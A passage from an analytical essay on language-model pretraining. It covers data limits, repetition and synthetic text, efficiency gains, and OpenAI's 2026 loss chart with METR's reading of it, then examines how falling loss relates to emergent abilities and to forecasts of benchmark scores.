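In the formula, only more training text can reduce the data penalty B/D^b, however large the model is. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and allows for several passes over the rest. The paper projected that developers would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

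The refit constants give a similar date. A model trained by the Chinchilla rule would need 300 trillion tokens at about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 80 times the compute used to train Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach that point in the spring of 2028.

Developers who want small, cheap models run short of text sooner. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained relative to the Chinchilla rule. If this means 100 times as many tokens per parameter, a run with a given amount of compute uses ten times the text and a tenth of the parameters that the rule recommends. Such a run would need 300 trillion tokens at only about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less compute than Grok 4 took.

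If developers ran out of new text, they could still lower the loss by enlarging their models. With 300 trillion tokens, the data penalty in the refit is 0.011, while the total reducible loss of the best model at 10²⁶ FLOP is 0.063. An enormous model could therefore remove up to five sixths of that reducible loss. With the original 2022 constants, it could remove at most about two thirds. Both calculations assume that the last trillion tokens are as useful as the first, which is doubtful if developers use their best text first.

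### The value of another pass

A developer who lacks fresh text can train on the same text again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, the source of the C4 constants in the earlier table, measured what repetition is worth. Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion tokens, and replaced the number of tokens in the formula with an effective number:

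D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. The first repetition is worth almost as much as fresh text, and each later one is worth about 6 per cent less than the one before. The table gives these values as multiples of the original text.

| Passes over the text | Value of the last pass | Value of all passes |
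|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 11.9 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 0 | 16.4 |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text. After 40 passes, another pass uses just as much compute but teaches the model almost nothing. Even unlimited repetition is no better than having about 16 times as much text, and with the C4 constants, a 16-fold increase would cut the data penalty by 63 per cent. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes much of this benefit because it allows for several passes. Going from four passes to an unlimited number would increase the effective amount of text by another factor of 4.4 at most.

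Repetition also limits how strictly developers can filter their training text, because stricter filtering leaves less of it and a large run must then repeat it more often. Patel and Han point to evidence that dozens of passes over a small, carefully filtered collection work less well than fewer passes over a larger one of lower average quality.

### Synthetic data

Developers can also train on text written by other models. The main worry is that errors build up when models learn from one another's output. If a word makes up one token in a thousand, it has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a 1,000-token sample of a model's writing. A new model trained only on that sample would be unlikely to produce the word. Over many generations, rare material disappears and the text becomes more uniform.

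Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They repeatedly fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model, first on Wikipedia text and then on text generated in the previous round. Its predictions of real text got worse, but much less so when they kept a tenth of the original data in every round.

Few developers would throw away their human text, so a more realistic test adds the synthetic text to it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and found that the error stopped building up from one generation of models to the next. This makes runaway degradation unlikely in a carefully managed collection, but it does not show that synthetic text can replace fresh text to lower the loss.

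Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) examined that question more directly in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* by training more than 1,000 models on different mixtures. When a third of the text was web pages rephrased by a model and the rest was ordinary web text, training reached the same held-out loss five to ten times faster than with ordinary text alone at the larger data budgets. Rephrased text alone was no faster than ordinary text, and synthetic textbooks alone gave a higher loss on many kinds of writing. Synthetic text therefore seems to work well only as a supplement to ordinary text. One plausible reason is that rephrasing presents a fact in more ways without adding many new facts.

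Generating synthetic text also takes compute. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so if the generator is as large as the model in training, generating all the text adds about a third to the compute used by the run. The hardware for this is growing quickly. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch's estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Capacity for generating training text may have grown at a different rate, because it is a different workload from running agents.

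Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which they regard as the crucial open question. They know of no particular reason to think it would fail to extend a training dataset much, but if it does fail, they expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall.

### Efficiency

Better methods let a developer reach the same loss with less compute. Researchers account for this gain with effective compute, which is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference year. If a 2025 method needs a tenth of the compute that a 2019 method needed to reach the same loss, a 2025 run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, with 2019 as the reference year.

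Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed published results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The margin of error on the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the yearly gain could be anywhere from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Amodei guessed about fourfold in his 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

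Some of the disagreement arises because a new method can save more compute in large runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues' work implies for 2012 to 2023. Their small experiments on individual innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. A developer who stops building larger models may therefore also lose part of the expected gain in efficiency.

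Patel and Han separated improvements in data from improvements in models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differed in network design and in how training adjusts the network. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered with a trained classifier.

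Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They did not compare losses on a held-out text because the training text varied, and any one held-out text would have favoured the models trained on similar text. They repeated runs with different random starting points to reduce the noise.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding the separate effects of data and model explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. Multiplying the gains gives about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, with data contributing 1.5-fold a year and models 1.2-fold.

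These runs used a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and the split between data and models could be very different at that larger scale. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less in large runs, since a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text. They also argue that model research has mainly made large runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory. Small runs seldom have those problems, so the experiment measures little of the benefit of solving them.

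The experiment probably measured the quality of text more than its quantity. With the refit constants, the best use of 10¹⁹ FLOP is to train a model of about 260 million parameters on 6.4 billion tokens, so even the 2019 collection would have been big enough. A developer running out of text at 10²⁸ FLOP would be short of quantity instead. The twelvefold gain also might not appear in the loss, because filtering for text that resembles exam questions and explanations could raise a benchmark score without improving predictions of ordinary writing.

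The results are good evidence that the choice of text was a large and neglected source of efficiency in small models, but weak evidence about how much frontier developers can still gain from it. Public methods also lag behind private ones. Nesov guesses from the published loss curves that techniques new in 2026 increased effective compute about threefold, but no outsider has measured the gain.

### Tenfold or threefold a year

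Effective compute would grow tenfold a year if training compute kept growing fivefold a year and efficiency doubled every year. It would grow about threefold a year if training compute stopped growing and efficiency improved at roughly the rate Ho and colleagues found. Under the refit exponent, the reducible loss would halve every 1.7 years with tenfold growth and every 3.5 years with threefold growth.

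The next table starts from the refit's predicted loss at 10²⁶ FLOP and assumes that an efficiency gain lowers the loss as much as multiplying compute by the same factor.

| Years from start | Reducible loss, tenfold | Total loss, tenfold | Reducible loss, threefold | Total loss, threefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 1.880 | 0.063 | 1.880 |
| 1 | 0.042 | 1.859 | 0.052 | 1.869 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 1.845 | 0.043 | 1.860 |
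| 3 | 0.018 | 1.836 | 0.035 | 1.852 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 1.825 | 0.024 | 1.841 |

After five years of tenfold annual growth, the reducible loss has fallen by 87 per cent but the total loss by only 3 per cent. With threefold annual growth, the reducible loss has fallen by 62 per cent and the total loss by 2 per cent.

The faster path also requires far more text. If fivefold growth in training compute supplies at least half of the tenfold growth on a logarithmic scale, a developer following the Chinchilla rule would pass 300 trillion tokens during the fourth year. The figures for the fifth year therefore depend on synthetic data, sources outside the public stock, or training methods that let models learn more from each token.

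## What the loss curves of frontier models show

Until November 2026, outsiders could not check projections like these against frontier models, because the companies kept the models' training losses secret. People who argued that pretraining had plateaued relied on press reports and their own impressions of the finished products.

### The stall reported in 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had fallen short of expectations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May that Orion would probably be significantly better than the previous flagship. When training ended, some employees who had tried the model said it surpassed its predecessors, but by far less than GPT-4 had surpassed GPT-3. One said Orion was better at language tasks but perhaps no better at others, such as coding. Employees and other researchers blamed a shortage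 of good text. They also said the synthetic text used to make up for the shortage made the new model too much like the old ones.

Reuters then reported that Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence, thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Three unnamed sources told Reuters that several leading developers had run into delays and disappointing results while trying to build models that outperform GPT-4.

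None of these reports gave a figure for the loss. The employees were judging how good Orion seemed, and a model can disappoint its users even if its loss falls as a scaling law predicts. They also set a high standard, the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which came out almost three years apart. Sutskever's view carried weight because he had been one of the leading champions of scaling, but Reuters paraphrased his remark about a plateau and gave no measurement to support it. He also stood to gain if investors believed that scale mattered less, because his new company had much less money than its rivals.

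OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its loss became public only 21 months later.

### The losses of OpenAI's models

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published a chart showing the losses of 13 OpenAI models, beginning with GPT-3.5. In OpenAI's post, he describes the test text as the company's current main evaluation dataset. It is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, so every model was tested on the same text, including those much older than the chart.

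The table lists the models in order of release. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from Pachocki, and those for the next four models come from Jared Kaplan's comparison, as reported by IT之家. The figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are based on thezvi's reading of the chart, and the one for GPT-5.6 Sol is based on Mustafa Suleyman's statement that the model's loss is in the same range as Microsoft's 0.819. Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.76 for a model that began to produce important results in mathematics. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) says the chart's labels suggest that this model was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining.

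| Base model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-5.2 | little different from GPT-4 | about 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | similar to GPT-4.5 | about 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.82 | 2.27 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 0.76 | 2.14 |

The chart also includes an unreleased internal model, and thezvi notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and this model.

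The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For nearly three years afterwards, the losses of OpenAI's models stayed between about 0.876 and 0.91, and most were close to 0.91. In 2026 the loss fell to 0.76. A model with that loss assigns the correct token a probability about 16 per cent higher than GPT-4 does, averaged as a geometric mean.

GPT-4.5's loss, a measurement that was missing in 2024, was 0.034 lower than GPT-4's and the lowest OpenAI had reached at the time, so larger-scale pretraining was still reducing loss. But the reduction was less than half that from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which fits the employees' disappointment.

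We can't tell whether the gain was also smaller than a scaling law would predict, because OpenAI has not published how much compute GPT-4.5 took. Suppose it took ten times as much as GPT-4. With the refit exponent of 0.178, the loss should then have fallen from 0.91 to about 0.81 if the floor is 0.60, and to about 0.71 if the floor is 0.30. The actual loss of 0.876 is well above both. Either the loss fell less than the law predicts, or loss on OpenAI's code falls with a smaller exponent than loss on the web text on which DeepMind trained its models, or the increase in compute was much smaller than tenfold. Under those two floors, 1.4 to 1.9 times GPT-4's compute would explain the result.

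### METR's two lines

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the chart two days after OpenAI published it. The analysis was done for METR, the non-profit that had examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn. The paper plots each model's loss against its release date and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year along the first line and by about 0.156 a year along the second, 7.1 times as fast. The plot includes the internal model, but the lines were fitted without it.

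Reducing the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the slower rate and less than a year at the faster one. Pachocki expects important new abilities when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two years and nine months at the slower rate and in less than five months at the faster one.

A fit like this shows clearly that the rate changed, but it estimates the new rate only roughly. The second line covers about nine months, so the figure of 0.156 a year is extrapolated from a measured fall of roughly 0.12. The line is also fitted to only a handful of models, so a single model released a few months earlier or later could change the slope considerably.

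The slope of the first line has a different problem, because several of the early points may represent the same pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places and o3 differs by 0.002, as we would expect if OpenAI built all three on the same base model or on close relatives. Each such product adds a point at about 0.90 and flattens the line. The slope therefore depends on how often OpenAI released new products from old pretraining, as well as how fast its pretraining improved.

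We can avoid this by counting only the models that set a new record. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so the record loss fell by 0.034 in 23 months, or 0.018 a year. Between GPT-4.5 and the publication of the chart, it fell by 0.116 in 21 months, or 0.066 a year, which is nearly four times as fast. This is a conservative estimate, because the second period includes more than a year in which OpenAI released nothing clearly better than GPT-4.5. The acceleration is still there, but its size depends heavily on which models we count and which start date we choose.

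The first part of the fall in loss during 2026 set no new record. GPT-5.5 had a much lower loss than GPT-5.2, but it only matched the loss that GPT-4.5 had reached over a year earlier.

### Acceleration or catching up

Under a scaling law with steadily growing inputs, the total loss falls by less each year, so steady growth cannot explain this bend. Unless the bend is a measurement error, growth in effective compute must have sped up. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes most of the steep fall to its long-term investment and only part to automation.

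gw gives a more detailed account of how this could have happened without any unusual speed-up in research. In this account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. It then solved the problems at about the time of a model with the internal name Spud, in March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as the result of two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its recent pretraining runs had used, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually put the length of the largest training runs at three or four months, so there was enough time.

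gw does not claim to have proved this, but regards it as the default explanation that any other has to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. The account has the advantage of explaining both halves of the chart, the long flat stretch and the sudden fall. Its weakness is that gw put it together after seeing the chart, from an executive's remark about his own product and from what gw calls common knowledge in the industry.

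We can check whether the numbers are plausible by calculating how fast effective compute would have to grow to produce METR's two slopes. The next table uses the refit exponent of 0.178 and assumes a typical loss of 0.90 in the first period and 0.82 in the second.

| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute before February 2026 | Growth after February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.2-fold a year | 5.4-fold a year |
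| 0.60 | 1.5-fold a year | 54-fold a year |

OpenAI's loss seems to have fallen abnormally slowly in the first period, whichever floor is assumed. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, not counting efficiency gains, but OpenAI's loss fell only as much as we would expect if its effective compute had grown by half or less. This supports the view that OpenAI was failing to scale up its pretraining, or was not trying to.

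The second period is harder to judge. If the floor is 0.30, OpenAI's progress in 2026 was no faster than the industry's growth in compute alone would predict, and only the earlier years need further explanation. If the floor is 0.60, growth was 54-fold a year, far beyond any normal trend. But it lasted only nine months, for a total increase of about 20-fold, which a company with two years of unused research and a large stock of new chips could plausibly achieve once. These estimates depend on an exponent measured on web text, and a smaller exponent for code would raise every figure in the table.

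If OpenAI was catching up, the loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up the backlog. If research itself has become faster, the loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster. The internal model's lower loss shows that the fall had not stopped at GPT-6.2 Astra. One model is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right, but several more generations could be.

### Anthropic and Microsoft

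A second company's data would help, because Anthropic has its own test text, tokenizer and history. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve next to OpenAI's on 4 December 2026. Both charts are described as showing loss falling over time, which does not establish that the curves bend in the same way or at the same time. METR fitted its lines before Anthropic published its curve, so the February breakpoint and the sevenfold change apply only to OpenAI.

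If both curves bent at the same date, that would be strong evidence against a measurement error by OpenAI, since the two companies would be unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. It would also weaken gw's account, which depends on problems specific to OpenAI.

AI systems kept improving during the years when the industry's loss was flat. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, have almost the same loss. Their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI still rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's reasoning models also improved while their loss stayed flat. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o1 but also a lower score, at 137 compared with 142.5.

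The index shows an acceleration at Anthropic. METR concluded from the company's internal data that its capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), thezvi explains that the case for an acceleration depends partly on unreleased models. Based on public models alone, someone could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Including the latest internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

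This acceleration is not a second observation of OpenAI's bend. It starts four months before the bend, and the index measures finished systems, so better post-training could have produced all of it without any change in the loss. The sizes of the two changes are not comparable either, because there is no fixed way to convert points on the index into units of loss.

Microsoft's 0.819 for MAI-2 Base is the only loss from another company that we can compare directly with OpenAI's. It is well below the loss of GPT-4.5, so OpenAI's progress in early 2026 did not depend on anything that only OpenAI could do. Microsoft has not published losses for a series of earlier models on OpenAI's test text, so we cannot infer its rate of progress. Suleyman describes Microsoft's access to the test text as a special case. He suggests that companies with different tokenizers may have to report bits per byte in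 future and will also need new evaluation datasets.

### Whether the bend is an artefact

Toby Ord, a philosopher who expects scaling to yield poor returns, worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of how the company took its measurements. thezvi, who reports Ord's concern, doubts that this is so but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. Such an artefact could arise in several ways, and we can estimate how large each effect would have to be.

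A change of tokenizer may partly explain the chart's shape. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI introduced o200k, which has about 200,000, for GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, and so a higher loss per token. If o200k needs 5 per cent fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, for example, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 is equivalent to 0.859 per cl100k token. thezvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, it understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the years before 2026 look flatter than they were.

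The switch of tokenizer could exaggerate the contrast between METR's two lines, but it cannot explain the fall in 2026, which came long afterwards. To reduce the loss from 0.876 to 0.76 without improving the model's predictions, OpenAI would have had to switch again, to a tokenizer that split the same code into 15 per cent more tokens. The last switch reduced the number of tokens. Publishing the results in bits per byte would remove the doubt.

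A change in the training text is a more serious possibility. The test consists entirely of code, so training on a larger share of code will lower this loss even if the models become no better at predicting anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the ordinary choices that still bring gains in pretraining. If OpenAI tripled the amount of code, and the data penalty for code depends only on how much code the model has seen, the penalty would shrink by a third under the refit exponent for data. OpenAI had a good commercial reason to do this, since writing software had become one of the main uses of its models.

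Patel and Han avoided comparing losses for this reason. According to Mint, Pachocki himself lists differences in training data among the difficulties of comparing companies. The same difficulty arises when comparing one company's models from different years. A fall in loss caused by extra code would still be a real improvement at predicting code, and probably a useful one, but it would not show that pretraining in general had accelerated. OpenAI could test this by publishing the 13 models' losses on prose, scientific papers and other kinds of text. If the bend appeared in all of them, the mix of training text could hardly be the cause.

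The age of the test text could have a similar effect. Code written in 2025 uses libraries and conventions that don't appear in training text from 2023. If the models up to GPT-5.2 relied on old pretraining and later ones were trained on recent text, the later models would have an advantage unrelated to scale or better methods. This advantage would appear suddenly, with the first models trained on the newer text, so it would look like a bend in the chart. The date of OpenAI's snapshot would show which models could have this advantage.

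Although the dataset is small, random error could not account for a fall in loss of 0.116, though it could easily account for the difference of 0.002 between o1 and o3. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the tokens are independent, the average has a standard error of about 0.005 with 100,000 tokens and 0.015 with only 10,000. The true error is larger, because tokens from the same file are not independent. But all the models are tested on the same text, so a difficult file raises every model's loss and mostly cancels out when we compare them. The greater danger is that the dataset is unrepresentative, since it comes from one company's codebase, and progress on that code may differ from progress on text in general.

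Leakage would occur if parts of the test text ended up in the training text. This is less likely than with a public benchmark because OpenAI's code is private, but engineers may have pasted parts of it into other documents or published them as open-source software. A model that had memorised a passage would predict it almost perfectly. For leakage to lower the loss from 0.876 to 0.76, later models would have had to memorise about 13 per cent of the test text that GPT-4.5 had not. That would be a gross failure of data handling at a company that uses this loss as its main measure of progress.

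Microsoft's result is also evidence against leakage, at least for the first part of the fall. Its model reached 0.819, and there is no obvious reason why Microsoft's training text would contain the same private code. This does not rule out leakage in GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored considerably lower.

Noise and a new tokenizer are therefore unlikely to have caused the fall in 2026, and leakage could have caused it only if it were very extensive. A change in the kind or age of the training text remains a plausible artefact, and could account for part of the bend even if no one made a mistake.

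### Dates and compute

The horizontal axis can mislead even if every loss on the chart is correct, because a release date is partly a business decision. A developer may hold a model back for safety tests or because it is too expensive to offer, so two models that finish training a year apart may come out in the same month. GPT-4 finished training months before its release. If OpenAI shortened the delay between training and release in 2026, the loss would appear to fall faster even if the pace of training had not changed.

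A fall in loss over time can also have two causes, which have different implications for a plateau. OpenAI's loss may have fallen because it used much more compute on each run, or because it used compute more efficiently. thezvi quotes Tenobrus, a pseudonymous METR employee writing in a personal capacity, who believes efficiency gains make up a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research and development.

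The chart that Raschka requested, with training compute on the horizontal axis, would help to distinguish the effect of more compute from that of better methods or data. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, they improved because OpenAI used more compute, as the existing scaling law predicts, and progress at this rate will require compute to keep growing just as fast. If they lie below that curve, OpenAI found better methods or data. The chart would also show whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the scaling law that its predecessors followed, the question behind the 2024 reports.

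The compute disclosures from Anthropic and METR are evidence against the idea that larger runs caused Anthropic's acceleration, but they do not cover the compute used for GPT-6.2 Astra.

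## How a lower loss turns into new abilities

OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A drop of only 0.15 can accompany a large difference in what the models can do, because the loss is an average over all tokens and the improvement may be concentrated on a few of them. If it all came from one token in twenty, the loss on those tokens fell by 3 and their probabilities rose about twentyfold, for instance from 4.5 to 90 per cent.

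A drop in average loss is probably spread unevenly across tokens, because a good model has little left to learn about most of them. In program code, it can already predict a closing bracket or the second half of a variable name almost perfectly. It can improve more where the next token depends on working something out, such as the value a function will return.

These few tokens can decide whether a long answer is right. Suppose solving a mathematical problem requires the model to choose the right step at ten points, and the rest is routine. A model that chooses correctly half the time at each point solves about one such problem in a thousand. If it chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time, it solves about 35 in a hundred. If such points make up one token in a thousand of the test text, this improvement lowers the measured loss by only about 0.0006.

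Loss can also fall without any gain in ability. Suppose a model has two possible answers and always gives the more probable one. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the loss on that token by 0.41, but the model would have answered correctly anyway. Raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 lowers the loss by only 0.20, yet turns a wrong answer into a right one. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how closely ability follows loss.

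### Equal losses, equal scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and network design. Three of them, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 trillion to 3 trillion tokens, and the team tested a saved copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. The team gave all of them 12 tests of general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension, school and professional examinations, and mathematical word problems.

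Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss had about the same test scores, whether they were small models trained for a long time or larger ones trained briefly. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell, with correlations between −0.96 and −0.99.

On the other four tests, by contrast, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually. These tests were MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions; C-Eval, its Chinese counterpart; GSM8K, a set of word problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On MMLU, where each question has four options, accuracy stayed at about 25 per cent while the loss was above 2.2. The 28 smaller models never scored far from chance on these tests.

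A threshold in loss would explain why some abilities once seemed to belong only to large models. When models train on similar amounts of text, the larger ones reach lower losses, so only they cross the threshold. A threshold in loss also implies one in compute. With the refit constants, an ability that requires a loss of 1.96 on DeepMind's text would appear at about 10²⁴ FLOP, and one that requires 1.88 would appear at about 10²⁶. No amount of pretraining on that text would produce an ability that required a loss below the floor of 1.817.

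Du and colleagues kept the text, tokenizer and design fixed, which isolates loss well but limits what we can learn from the experiment about OpenAI's chart, where the training text changed over the years. They also checked their result on Meta's LLaMA models, using points read from published charts, and most of the models fell on a common curve. The largest model was the exception. During the first tenth of its training, it scored worse than smaller ones at the same loss, possibly because Meta had smoothed its curves. The agreement among the four tests at 2.2 is weaker evidence than it would be if they were all separate, since two of the tests contain the same problems in different languages. Du and colleagues warn that larger models may not reach any new thresholds.

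### Emergence and its critics

The dispute over sudden abilities began before this experiment. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if large models had it and smaller ones did not. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the suddenness came from how researchers scored the tests. Giving credit only for completely correct answers can hide steady progress. In the ten-point example, raising the success rate at each point from 50 to 70 per cent lifts the share of complete solutions only from 0.1 to 3 per cent. An equal rise, from 70 to 90 per cent, lifts it to 35 per cent, so the ability seems to appear suddenly.

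Du and colleagues tested this explanation on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can rise even while the model still chooses a wrong one. This probability also began to improve only when the loss fell below the threshold.

The other was the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. This score did improve while the loss was still above the threshold, but it got no better than 0.75, which a model can score without knowing anything by giving each of four options a probability of 25 per cent. The early improvement therefore came from models learning to spread their guesses evenly. An unfamiliar question format cannot easily explain the threshold either, because a reading test called RACE has a similar format and models improved steadily on it from the start.

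This is good evidence that some abilities begin at a threshold in loss, at least on examinations. Strict scoring could still explain part of the apparent suddenness on word problems, which require several correct steps. Whichever explanation is right, the change matters to anyone who needs a complete answer. A program that is 95 per cent correct may not run at all, so a model that improves steadily at writing the parts of a program can still become useful suddenly.

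### Forecasting scores from compute

If thresholds were everywhere, developers could not forecast scores from small models. Jakub Krajewski and others at Apple tested how well such forecasts work, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). They carried out 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and found that scores on many tests follow a simple law:

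−ln Q = A/C^α

Here Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero, and C is training compute. A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. If α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q. A score that starts at 1 per cent would then rise to 10, 32, 56, 75 and 87 per cent over five such increases. On a chart, the score appears to stay flat, rise sharply and then level off, although the same law holds throughout.

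The team fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 tests, the forecasts missed by an average of 2 percentage points and by at most 5.6 points, on GSM8K. The team also tried the usual method, which forecasts a loss from compute and then a score from that loss. In this comparison, the usual method had an average error of 6 to 7 per cent of the score, while the direct law's was about 2 per cent.

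Loss and scores still moved together closely in these experiments. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the poorer forecasts to errors in the predicted loss, which grow when the second step converts them into scores. When ability changes steeply with loss, a tiny error in the loss becomes a large one in the score. The direct law, however, holds for only one training recipe. If a developer finds better methods or text, the same compute produces a higher score, and the developer has to fit the constants again.

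The direct law also cannot predict when an ability will first appear. The team left out results within 5 percentage points of chance because they were too noisy, so every forecast concerns an ability that smaller models already have. Which abilities improve also depends on the training text. When the team trained models only on C4, a collection of web text, scores on general questions kept improving with compute, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Someone tracking only the falling loss on ordinary web text would not have seen this difference.

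A forecast can also be accurate overall and wrong about particular problems. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But as Krajewski and colleagues note, models sometimes got worse at individual problems as they grew, even when the overall trend was smooth. Anyone worried about one dangerous ability would want a forecast for it specifically, which is harder to make.

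### Abrupt learning within a run

Sudden changes also occur while a single model trains. One involves induction heads, mechanisms inside a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. After one mention of "Tobias Finch", for example, they make "Finch" more likely after the next "Tobias". Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that induction heads form during a short period early in training. At about the same time, models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss curve shows a small bump.

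Another kind of sudden change is grokking, which Power and colleagues described. A network first memorises its training examples but still fails on new ones. Much later, its performance on new examples rises from chance to perfect. This change is hard to predict from the training loss, which is already close to zero when the change begins.

Both cases show that gradual training can produce a new mechanism quickly. They don't show that a model's general ability will leap, because a large model learns many things at different times. If it learned 1,000 skills at different times, and each was learned suddenly and lowered the loss by 0.0005, the loss would fall by 0.5 in total along a curve that looked smooth. Zou and colleagues' theory describes a similar process, in which a model learns common patterns first and rare ones later.

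For many abilities to leap at once, a model would have to learn many skills at the same time, or learn one skill that many others depend on. Induction heads are an example of such a shared skill, and their formation visibly changed the loss because repeated names and phrases are common in text. A later mechanism that helped mainly with difficult reasoning could affect so few tokens that the loss would not visibly change.

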